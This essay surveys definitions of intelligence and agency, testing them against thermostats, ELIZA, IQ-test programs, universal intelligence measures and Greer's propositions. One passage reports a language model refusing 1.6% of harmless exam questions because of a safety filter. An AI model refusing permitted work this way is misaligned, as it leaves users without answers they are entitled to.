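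One could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the boiler. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes in the analysis. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C might have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. The thermostat adapts whenever it switches on if any change in output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

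This is much the same problem as with "model" in Proposition 1, where a broken thermostat behaves correctly according to a true description of itself. Some frames may still be better than others. A passenger's speed also depends on a frame, since she may be still relative to the train but travelling at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically and leave open how to choose among them. They mention Dennett's criterion, which is to prefer whichever frame predicts best.

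*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) rejects the conclusion because it would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. The paper instead classifies systems by their internal workings. Class I systems respond directly to the current input, Class II systems also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change as a result of what the system has done. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

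Thermostats are hard to classify even in this scheme. Kagan and colleagues put the classic on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for the same kind of controller. They also define Class I systems as those whose input can be worked out from their output, apart from noise. But a thermostat may have the heat on in a room at 5 °C or at 15 °C. McCarthy's thermostat belongs in Class II, because at exactly the set temperature the heat may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. In any case, it is not in Class III, so Kagan and colleagues would deny that it is an agent.

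*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) agrees, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a setting but never weighs how much the difference matters. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) accepts that different fields may need different concepts of agency and that thermostats are "agent-like" in a broad, metaphorical sense, but it reserves its own concept for systems that deliberate.

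### Agency and intelligence

None of these tests was meant to detect intelligence, and Abel and colleagues remark that nobody yet understands well how intelligence and agency are related. Either can occur without the other. AlphaGo's network stops changing after training. If the rules of Go changed so that capturing stones lost points, the trained network would still capture them, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. But anyone who thinks playing Go well shows intelligence will still want to call the network intelligent at Go.

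Suppose an engineer adds a line of code to an ordinary thermostat so that it reverses its signal from then on if the room has become colder after ten minutes of calling for heat. This thermostat would adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler, so it seems to pass the test that AlphaGo's network fails. It also changes its own rule as a result of what it has done, as Class III requires. But the same line of code will turn off a working heater if somebody leaves a window open on a freezing day and the room gets colder. Hardly anyone would think this thermostat more intelligent than the network, or much more intelligent than it was before the change.

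## How have simple programs fared on behavioural tests of intelligence?

Some very simple programs have taken tests meant for people and done surprisingly well. The most famous is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it can answer the sentence "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the patterns that belong to this keyword. One of them is

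(0 YOU 0 ME),

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this pattern, which divides it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Another rule builds the reply:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU).

The 3 stands for the third part of the sentence, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". By the same rule, "You purple me" would become "What makes you think I purple you", because the meaning of the third part makes no difference.

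If ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes a remark that would suit almost any conversation, or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user who has mentioned her boyfriend and her father types only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. ELIZA could have asked this seemingly perceptive question after any other word that was not one of its keywords.

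Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users credited it with knowledge and insight in the same way. Weizenbaum wanted his explanation of how the program worked to stop readers from considering it intelligent.

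This change of mind is compatible with a behavioural definition of intelligence, even though ELIZA gives the same replies before and after the explanation. Someone who learns the rules also learns how ELIZA would respond to sentences that nobody has typed yet, such as "You purple me", so she can change her mind because of its behaviour alone.

### ELIZA and the language models

ELIZA has since taken the Turing test alongside modern language models. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments in which interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time and had five minutes to tell them apart. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment service, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. They played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had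 eight messages.

Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new players. The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the person.

| Program | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
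| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

In the five-minute games, human opponents beat ELIZA 77% of the time but beat GPT-4.5 with a persona only 27% of the time.

ELIZA failed the test, since guessing would have given it 50%. It still came fairly close to a forecast of Turing's, that by about 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. (As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction and not his criterion for passing.)

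The comparison between programs is stronger evidence against the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 without a persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of players. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had already found that ELIZA passed in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%, even though GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could not.

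The interrogators' reasons help to explain this. Some who chose ELIZA as the human wrote that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. It seemed human to them because it lacked the polite helpfulness they expected of a machine. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Those who chose a witness as the human because it did not know something were unusually likely to be right.

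Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's "internal model" of a human being. Real people do not always fit that model. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators judged a third of the real people to be machines.

This result is awkward for Greer. If a person's model is what others expect of a human being, then GPT-4.5 with a persona was more intelligent, by the human standard, than the people it competed against. If the model is a true description of how people behave, then the interrogators, like someone who expects all rocks to sink, were using the wrong standard.

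Other experiments suggest that the result depends on how people and machines communicate. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, partly because language models have less Finnish to learn from. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. They did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. With so few games, however, the judges' true accuracy could still be about two in three. Machines seem easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

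### A short program takes twelve IQ tests

An IQ test depends less on impressions, because the examiner has a list of correct answers. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines that looks for keywords to identify the type of question and then applies a method for that type. To find the next number in a sequence, it checks for patterns that IQ tests often use, such as adding the same amount each time. To find two letters that complete both "wi.." and "..nt", it searches a list of words until it finds letters that fit both, such as "re" for "wire" and "rent".

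The program could continue sequences of numbers or letters and complete words, but little else. Sanghi and Dowe sketched methods for number grids, directions, comparisons and codes but had not yet added them to the program, and they expected that even describing pictures to it would be hard. When the program could not answer a question with n possible answers, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing. They also reworded most questions by hand, for example changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt".

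| Test | Program's score | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck 1 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 2 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 3 | 101 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 4 | 103.25 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 5 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 6 | 95 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 7 | 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 8 | 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian website's test | 60 | 100 |

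The program averaged 96 across twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. But eight of the tests came from one psychologist, Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those and only 78 on the other four. It did well at mathematics and patterns, and badly at general knowledge and language.

Sanghi and Dowe allow that some readers might conclude that the program is intelligent. They themselves argue that an IQ test is easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner asks a fixed list of questions, regardless of the answers. Turing's interrogator can follow up an answer, for example by asking why "re" is correct or what "rent" means. The program could not have handled such follow-up questions, since even a small change in a question's wording could defeat it.

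The tests may still be informative about people. Someone who can continue a difficult sequence of numbers can usually understand new instructions, explain her answer and learn from a mistake. The program's score was no evidence that it could do any of these things.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let a computer take a specially written set of intelligence tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 960-line program had already done quite well on standard tests. They argue that IQ tests rely on assumptions about human test-takers that need not hold for machines. Detterman's challenge was harder than the 2003 tests because nobody could have prepared a program for his questions. Sanghi and Dowe admit that their program would fail a test of unfamiliar question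 types.

### Triangles that fight

People readily see minds in things far simpler than ELIZA. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduates a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the viewers only to write down what happened. One viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In one story, two men fight over a girl, who hides from them in a room and later escapes with the second man.

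The shapes were pieces of cardboard, which the film-makers moved slightly between exposures. The large triangle seems to chase the disc, but it would have followed the same path if the disc had gone the other way. Talk of fights and chases is still useful, and Heider and Simmel used it in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. McCarthy was right that such language can help people understand a thing, and in this case it helps even though the shapes have no desires.

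In another experiment, Heider and Simmel asked 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people and describe their characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, or something similar. Thirteen called the small triangle clever, crafty or the like, and three called the large one stupid. Greer's argument about the "stupid" ant would therefore imply that a piece of cardboard has some intelligence too. These viewers were following instructions, but those in the first experiment had seen characters without prompting.

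The viewers were partly right to detect intelligence, since the film-makers had planned every movement in the film, but wrongly attributed it to the triangles.

### Capable systems that make mistakes

An if-then-else statement almost never goes wrong, but much more capable systems do. In November 2026, the same month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported how 18 language models did on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

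The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same ability but differ in small ways, such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then worked out how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

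To see why the stricter score is lower, suppose that a model answers a question correctly c times out of six. If we pick four of the six tries at random, the chance that all four are correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For c = 5, this is 5/15, or 1/3. A model that always gets three questions in a family right, and gets the fourth right five times out of six, is correct on 23 of its 24 tries, or about 96%. But its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or about 33%. The best models' overall scores fell much less than this because they answered most families perfectly.

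When writing the exam, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use. Human raters with only a pen and paper or a plain scratchpad were right 91% of the time on the original question from each family, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody tested whether the raters would give the same answers again.

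Equating intelligence with correctness gives implausible results. If one wrong answer made a system unintelligent, as it makes a program incorrect, none of the 18 models would be intelligent, and neither would any human. If intelligence were instead the share of answers that are correct, the cash machine's if-then-else statement, which outranked its own programmer, would also outrank GPT-6.2 Astra and the human raters.

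### Measuring each system by its own model

A defender of Greer would reply that these percentages come from different exams. The if-then-else statement only has to compare two numbers, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra has to count mugs, follow instructions and read handwriting. The statement would score zero on Humanity's First Exam. On this view, the statement is fully intelligent as an if-then-else statement and GPT-6.2 Astra is largely intelligent as a language model, but their scores can't be used to rank one above the other.

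This reply avoids the absurd ranking, but only by making it impossible to compare systems. We cannot say whether a child with full marks in a spelling test is better at spelling than a surgeon is at surgery, because the two skills have no common scale. IQ scores allow comparisons between people only because many people answer the same questions. If each system has its own model, Proposition 1 cannot support even the obvious judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than an if-then-else statement.

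It would also be hard to compare the 18 language models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer on 1.6% of its tries because a safety filter or similar mechanism stopped it. Kelly and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. But if its maker specified that it should refuse whenever the filter is triggered, the refusals were correct by the system's own model. Counting them as correct would raise its consistency score from 63% to 67%.

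Two systems can still be compared on a task that both can do. The if-then-else statement and GPT-6.2 Astra could each check the numbers that customers type into a cash machine. A bank would choose the statement because it is cheaper and more reliable. But GPT-6.2 Astra could have written the statement, and hardly anyone would conclude that the statement is the more intelligent of the two.

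## What would a definition need to add to exclude simple programs?

GPT-6.2 Astra can do many more kinds of task than the cash machine's if-then-else statement. Some definitions of intelligence make this variety the main requirement, and others require a system to learn or adapt. Six systems are useful for testing these definitions: the if-then-else statement, a memory chip, the program that finds square roots by Newton's method, a thermostat, Block's table of every sensible conversation, and a current language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Under Proposition 1, all six are intelligent as long as they work properly. Most people would want to exclude at least the first four.

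### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

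The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on one particular general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*.
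- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for the most.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but a toy version with two environments illustrates it. Each environment has ten rounds. In each round, a light is on or off, and the agent can press a button or not. In Match, the agent earns 0.1 each time it presses with the light on or doesn't press with the light off. In Reverse, it earns 0.1 for doing the opposite. Let K be 3 for Match and 4 for Reverse, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16.

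An if-then-else statement that presses the button when the light is on earns every reward in Match and none in Reverse. A simple learner guesses in the first round, checks whether it got a reward, and follows the correct rule from then on. Its expected reward is 0.95 in either environment.

| Agent | Reward in Match | Reward in Reverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then-else statement | 1 | 0 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.125 |
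| Simple learner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1/8 × 0.95 + 1/16 × 0.95 = 0.178 |

The learner scores higher overall, although the statement is better at Match.

Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank real and imaginary agents. They put Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learner. This learner records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time, and acts at random the other 10%. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. An agent with a longer memory would do better than the basic learner, since it could discover that an environment rewards it for alternating between two actions. An agent that also looks two steps ahead would climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, even though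 the climb itself brings no reward.

By this measure the statement, the chip, the square-root program and the thermostat all score very low, because each succeeds in only a few of the environments. But they all score above zero in universal intelligence, as even a rock does, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. To exclude anything completely, one would have to choose a minimum score.

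Block's table does extremely well even when a definition requires breadth. Legg and Hutter accept this and write that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Requiring breadth therefore answers the complaint that simple programs do too little, but not the complaint that a system only looks things up.

### Intelligent choices that turn out badly

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. IQ tests are based on the same assumption. The next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to be 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and for k = 5 it gives 58, which would be marked wrong.

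A preference for simplicity sometimes leads to disaster, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person will be saying yes, but if you say yes to the thirteenth, he will shoot you. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that saying yes is the more intelligent choice, although it is less successful.

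If correct behaviour is whatever turns out best, then the dim person behaved correctly, which is a problem for Proposition 1. Greer could reply that behaviour is correct if it makes sense given what the entity knows. But Proposition 1 does not explain what makes sense given what an entity knows.

### A practical test

Nobody can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by using random programs in a tiny programming language as environments. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically count for more. The agent receives a reward between −100 and 100 each round, and a trial can last 100,000 rounds. Legg and Veness tested most of the agents on 10,000 programs.

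An agent that acted at random scored zero. Freq, which ignores its observations and usually repeats the action with the highest average reward, did better. Three versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring after each observation, scored higher still. MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures, did best in the longest trials, but it learned slowly and did not come first in shorter ones.

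In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the test and found the same order of agents. He also tried 840 different settings of MC-AIXI. Its average score was 47.5 after 100,000 rounds, but the averages for different groups of settings ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. The order changed when he varied the number of actions available to the agents, which Legg and Veness had not found. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) considers the test reliable on the whole, but says the differences between agents are small and the test's environments may not be complex enough.

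Legg and Veness run every test program twice, swapping gains and losses in one of the runs. An agent that ignores its rewards acts the same way in both runs, so on average it loses in one what it gains in the other. Hard-coded programs such as the cash machine's statement, the thermostat, the square-root program and Deep Blue would therefore score zero, like the random agent, no matter how well they do their usual jobs.

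This test excludes simple programs because they don't respond to success or failure, not because they are narrow. It doesn't exclude every hard-coded system, since a table that paired every possible history of observations and rewards with a good action would do very well on it.

The test may also undervalue people. Legg and Veness mention a related experiment in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect this was because its environments followed random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. If a definition ranked a few lines of Q-learning above a person, it would still overrate simple programs, even if it excluded the if-then-else statement.

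### Choosing the reference machine

An environment's weight depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one computer's language may be long in another's. If a different machine needs 8 bits instead of 4 to describe Reverse, the weight of Reverse falls from 1/16 to 1/256, and the learner's score falls to 0.122. The if-then-else statement still scores 0.125, so it now counts as more intelligent than the learner.

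Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that one can go much further. For any policy that a computer can carry out, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. The policy may even be to do nothing. Their construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the policy that should win, such as doing nothing.
2. Design an environment that treats the agent normally as long as it follows this policy, but never rewards it again once it does anything else.
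3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it outweighs all the others.

An agent that tries anything new will lose nearly all its future reward, so doing nothing is almost the best policy. The same method can make good agents score badly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same reference machine. On a different machine, it can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective.

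The construction resembles the trivial specification "return whatever this routine returns", which made every program correct. In both cases, someone picks a standard to suit behaviour they have already seen. But a test that gives nearly all its weight to one environment doesn't measure success in a *wide range* of environments, so Legg and Hutter can fairly say that it no longer fits their informal definition. It is harder for them to say exactly which machines are acceptable. Leike and Hutter regard the rigged machines as unnatural, but they report that the most notable attempt to define a natural one failed. One could require a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard computer, but someone would then have to choose that computer.

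Leike and Hutter also show that a finite table can come as close as one likes to the score of any agent, including AIXI, if distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The table only has to store what the agent would do in the first k rounds. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, a table for 90 rounds comes within 0.01 of the agent's score. Even if the environment could send only two signals, that table would need about 10²⁷ entries.

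### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging an agent's decisions across many environments, but they object to giving simple environments more weight. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. In their view, machine learning researchers have good practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as reducing computation, but these are not reasons to think that the world is simple.

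Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in a sum like Legg and Hutter's. There are infinitely many environments, but only finitely many have programs shorter than a thousand bits. If the weights add up to a finite total, every environment beyond some level of complexity must have a tiny weight. However, this does not explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit of program length. The total would still be finite if environments with programs of about a thousand bits had most of the weight and those with programs of ten bits had very little.

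The objection matters more for ranking fairly similar agents than for excluding the if-then-else statement. The statement can succeed in so few environments that almost any scoring method that gives significant weight to a varied set of them will give it a low score.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

A system could do well in many environments because its programmers prepared it for each of them. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar task, he considers the more intelligent one to be whichever started with less built-in knowledge or needed less practice. Like Choi's density, this definition compares what a system can do with what it already contains, but it counts only new skills.

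The square-root program performs its skill perfectly but did not acquire it, so it scores zero. The same is true of the thermostat, the if-then-else statement and the 960-line program that took IQ tests. Block's table has every conversational skill one could want, but it also scores zero because its makers supplied them all.

A memory chip is a slightly harder case. It can store a telephone number in a fraction of a second and keep it for years, which most people cannot do. But it can then only return that number. Chollet requires a system to cope with situations that differ from those it has practised on, and the chip cannot do this.

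A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples. After seeing three sentences in a made-up code that drops the first letter of every word, it can usually code a fourth. It therefore has some intelligence by Chollet's definition. But it gained this ability by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may learn much less efficiently than a child.

Chollet also designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Stored answers are of little help because there are few examples and the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle.

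Even so, an ARC score measures skill, because it counts the puzzles a system solves. If two programs each solve 80 puzzles out of 100, but one was trained on a handful of similar puzzles and the other on a million, they have the same score but differ greatly in intelligence by Chollet's definition. An ARC score is therefore evidence of intelligence in his sense only if we also know how the system was trained and what its developers built into it.

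Built-in knowledge is hard to measure, especially in people. A baby is born with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how many bits that amounts to. But a definition that requires acquiring skill would still exclude an if-then-else statement, because it acquires none.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

The AI researcher Pei Wang also bases intelligence on experience, but he emphasises the conditions under which a system has to work. *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as a form of adaptation, the ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". For Wang, this means that the system must be finite, be open to unexpected problems, and work in real time.

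He contrasts intelligent systems with *instinctive* ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem. An ordinary program is instinctive because it gives the same output for a given input every time it runs. An intelligent system changes its solutions as it gains experience, and the changes help it adapt. The adaptation condition is necessary because a program that alternated between a right and a wrong answer would also change its solutions. The statement, the chip, the square-root program and the thermostat are all instinctive.

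Block's table is difficult to exclude. Because its replies depend on the whole conversation so far, it will play a new card game sensibly once an interrogator has taught it the rules, and it will stop making a mistake once she has pointed it out. The same remark may therefore get a better reply later on. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that we usually judge intelligence from the outside, since any difference inside a system will eventually show in its behaviour. By that standard, the table seems to adapt as well as a person would.

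The clause about insufficient knowledge excludes the table. The table already holds a good reply to everything the interrogator might type, including everything about the new card game, so it never has to work with less knowledge than it needs.

Legg and Hutter reject the clause about limited resources as either unnecessary or wrong. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every system has to cope with them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to call an enormously powerful machine unintelligent just because it had all the computing power it needed. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

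Wang's requirement that an intelligent system work with insufficient knowledge and resources would exclude some simple programs. A noughts-and-crosses chip that stores a good move for every position is finite and real, but it fails the requirement because it already has all the knowledge it will ever need. This explains why a person who works out a good move seems to show intelligence that the chip does not. The requirement also has a strange consequence for AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition but is not intelligent at all by Wang's, because it needs unlimited computing power.

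Wang allows for degrees of intelligence. Other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if it adapts faster, accepts more kinds of input or uses its resources more efficiently. A system that is more intelligent than m of n comparable systems has a degree of m/n. A robot that is more intelligent than three of five comparable robots therefore has a degree of 0.6. If a factory then makes five robots less intelligent than this one, this robot's degree rises to 0.8, although it has not changed. The number can rank comparable systems but does not show how intelligent any of them is.

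### Following precedent

Another proposal defines an intelligent system as one that extends examples of the right thing to do to new situations, as a common-law court decides a new case by following earlier ones. This stays close to Greer's idea of correct behaviour, but the examples supply the standard he left out. The definition also needs no fixed goal, so it may fit people better than Legg and Hutter's formula does, since few people spend their lives maximising a single number.

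It is hard to say what counts as doing the same thing. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people say "ijk" should change to "ijl", because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But "ijd" also follows the example, since it replaces the last letter with d. For "xyz" there is no next letter, and people disagree about the answer. One could choose the answer with the simplest explanation, but the definition would then depend on a measure of simplicity, as Legg and Hutter's does.

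Taken literally, the proposal does not exclude the if-then-else statement. When a customer types a wrong number that nobody has typed before, the statement responds as it does to any other wrong number, and that response is correct. The dung beetle also repeats its usual behavior in a new situation when it goes through the motions of plugging its nest without a ball of dung. To exclude both, the definition has to require that the system itself work out what to do from the examples. A programmer worked this out for the statement, and evolution produced the beetle's behavior. A language model works it out itself, at least when someone gives it examples of a new task.

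### Greer's own additions

The 2026 version of Greer's paper adds three propositions and a final definition. According to Proposition 3, a more intelligent system will "try to stay the same", to save energy and remember what it knows. Greer reasons that there is little need to change when all is well, and that a more intelligent system will already know the answer. This is nearly the opposite of Wang's view. And because an if-then-else statement stays the same far more reliably than any person, the proposition does not exclude it.

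Proposition 4 equates intelligence with making the smallest change that a new situation requires, relative to how much the system is able to change. Greer adds that a system shows some intelligence if its changes get smaller from one step to the next. A cup of tea at 80 °C meets this second condition as it cools in a 20 °C room. Its temperature might fall by 12 degrees in the first few minutes, by 9.6 in the next few, and then by 7.7.

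Under Proposition 5, an entity has higher intelligence if it can "correctly and consistently overrule its environment", where overruling might only mean preserving something. Greer thinks consistency would rule out accidents and imply that a program was aware of what it was doing. But a thermostat that keeps a house at 20 °C through a freezing night overrules its environment correctly and consistently, and hardly anyone would infer that it is aware of doing so.

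The final definition is more demanding. It begins with Proposition 1 and adds several requirements, which the cash machine's statement meets only in part:

| Requirement | Does the if-then-else statement meet it? |
|---|---|
| Behave correctly inside its model | Yes |
| Keep this up in competing environments | Probably, since it compares numbers in the same way whatever else is going on |
| Be aware of success and failure | No, it never finds out whether it paid the right person |
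| Succeed with a minimum of effort | Yes, it makes only one comparison |
| Adapt after failure | No |

Requiring awareness and adaptation excludes an if-then-else statement, yet Greer still says in the same paper that such a statement is intelligent and that each part of a robot may be wholly intelligent. He might mean the extra requirements as an ideal, since he writes that an entity "should" be aware of success and failure. In that case Proposition 1 is still sufficient for intelligence, and the final definition excludes nothing. If he means them as conditions, he has to withdraw most of the examples that made his view distinctive.

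Even as conditions, they fail to exclude some very simple systems. The square-root program uses the error in each guess to make a better one, so in a weak sense it is aware of success and failure and adapts after failure. The same is true of server memory that stops using its faulty regions. Greer could require a richer kind of awareness, but then he would need to explain what that is.

### Jack and Jill

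Greer also proposes a number for comparing how intelligently two systems behave. For each step, let C be the amount of change that the system applies, Cp the amount of relevant change that it could have applied, and Ca the total amount of change possible. The score is the average of

Cp / (C × Ca)

over all the steps, and Greer states that a smaller score is better.

In Greer's example, a problem requires skill A and then skill C. Jack, a trainee, has only skills A and B, while Jill, an expert, has skills A to E. Each gets one step right and one step wrong. Greer sets the total possible change at 1 for Jack and 2 for Jill, and gives each wrong step a minus sign.

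| Solver | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Uses A, which is right: +1/(1 × 1) | Uses B, which is wrong: −0/(1 × 1) | 1 |
| Jill | Uses E, which is wrong: −1/(1 × 2) | Uses C, which is right: +1/(1 × 2) | 0 |

Under Greer's rule that smaller scores are better, Jill should win, because Jack's score is higher. Greer instead concludes that Jack did better, because he got something right with so few skills. Taking the average instead of the total would halve Jack's score and leave Jill's at zero, so Jill would still win. The formula also contains no minus signs, and without them Jack scores 1 + 0 and Jill scores 1/2 + 1/2, which is a tie.

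Ranking systems by this score doesn't give sensible results in general, whether higher or lower scores count as more intelligent. The if-then-else statement always picks the right one of two actions, while a surgeon might always pick the right one of a hundred. If one action is relevant each time, the statement scores 1/2 per step and the surgeon scores 1/100. If higher scores are better, the statement is more intelligent than the surgeon. If lower scores are better, the surgeon is more intelligent than the statement, but a system that is always wrong has a negative score and ranks above both.

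### An expert who has stopped learning

Definitions that require learning or adaptation seem to exclude some people. A chess master who lost the ability to form lasting memories would never learn another opening, and she would forget each game by the next day. But she could still beat nearly everyone she played, often in positions she had never seen before, and few people would say she was no longer intelligent.

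Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill suggests the reply that her chess is a skill she acquired through the intelligence she used to have. Intelligence would then be the ability to acquire skills, and she could lose it while keeping the skills she already had. This reply is consistent, but it does not fit the way she plays, because she has to find moves that she never learned.

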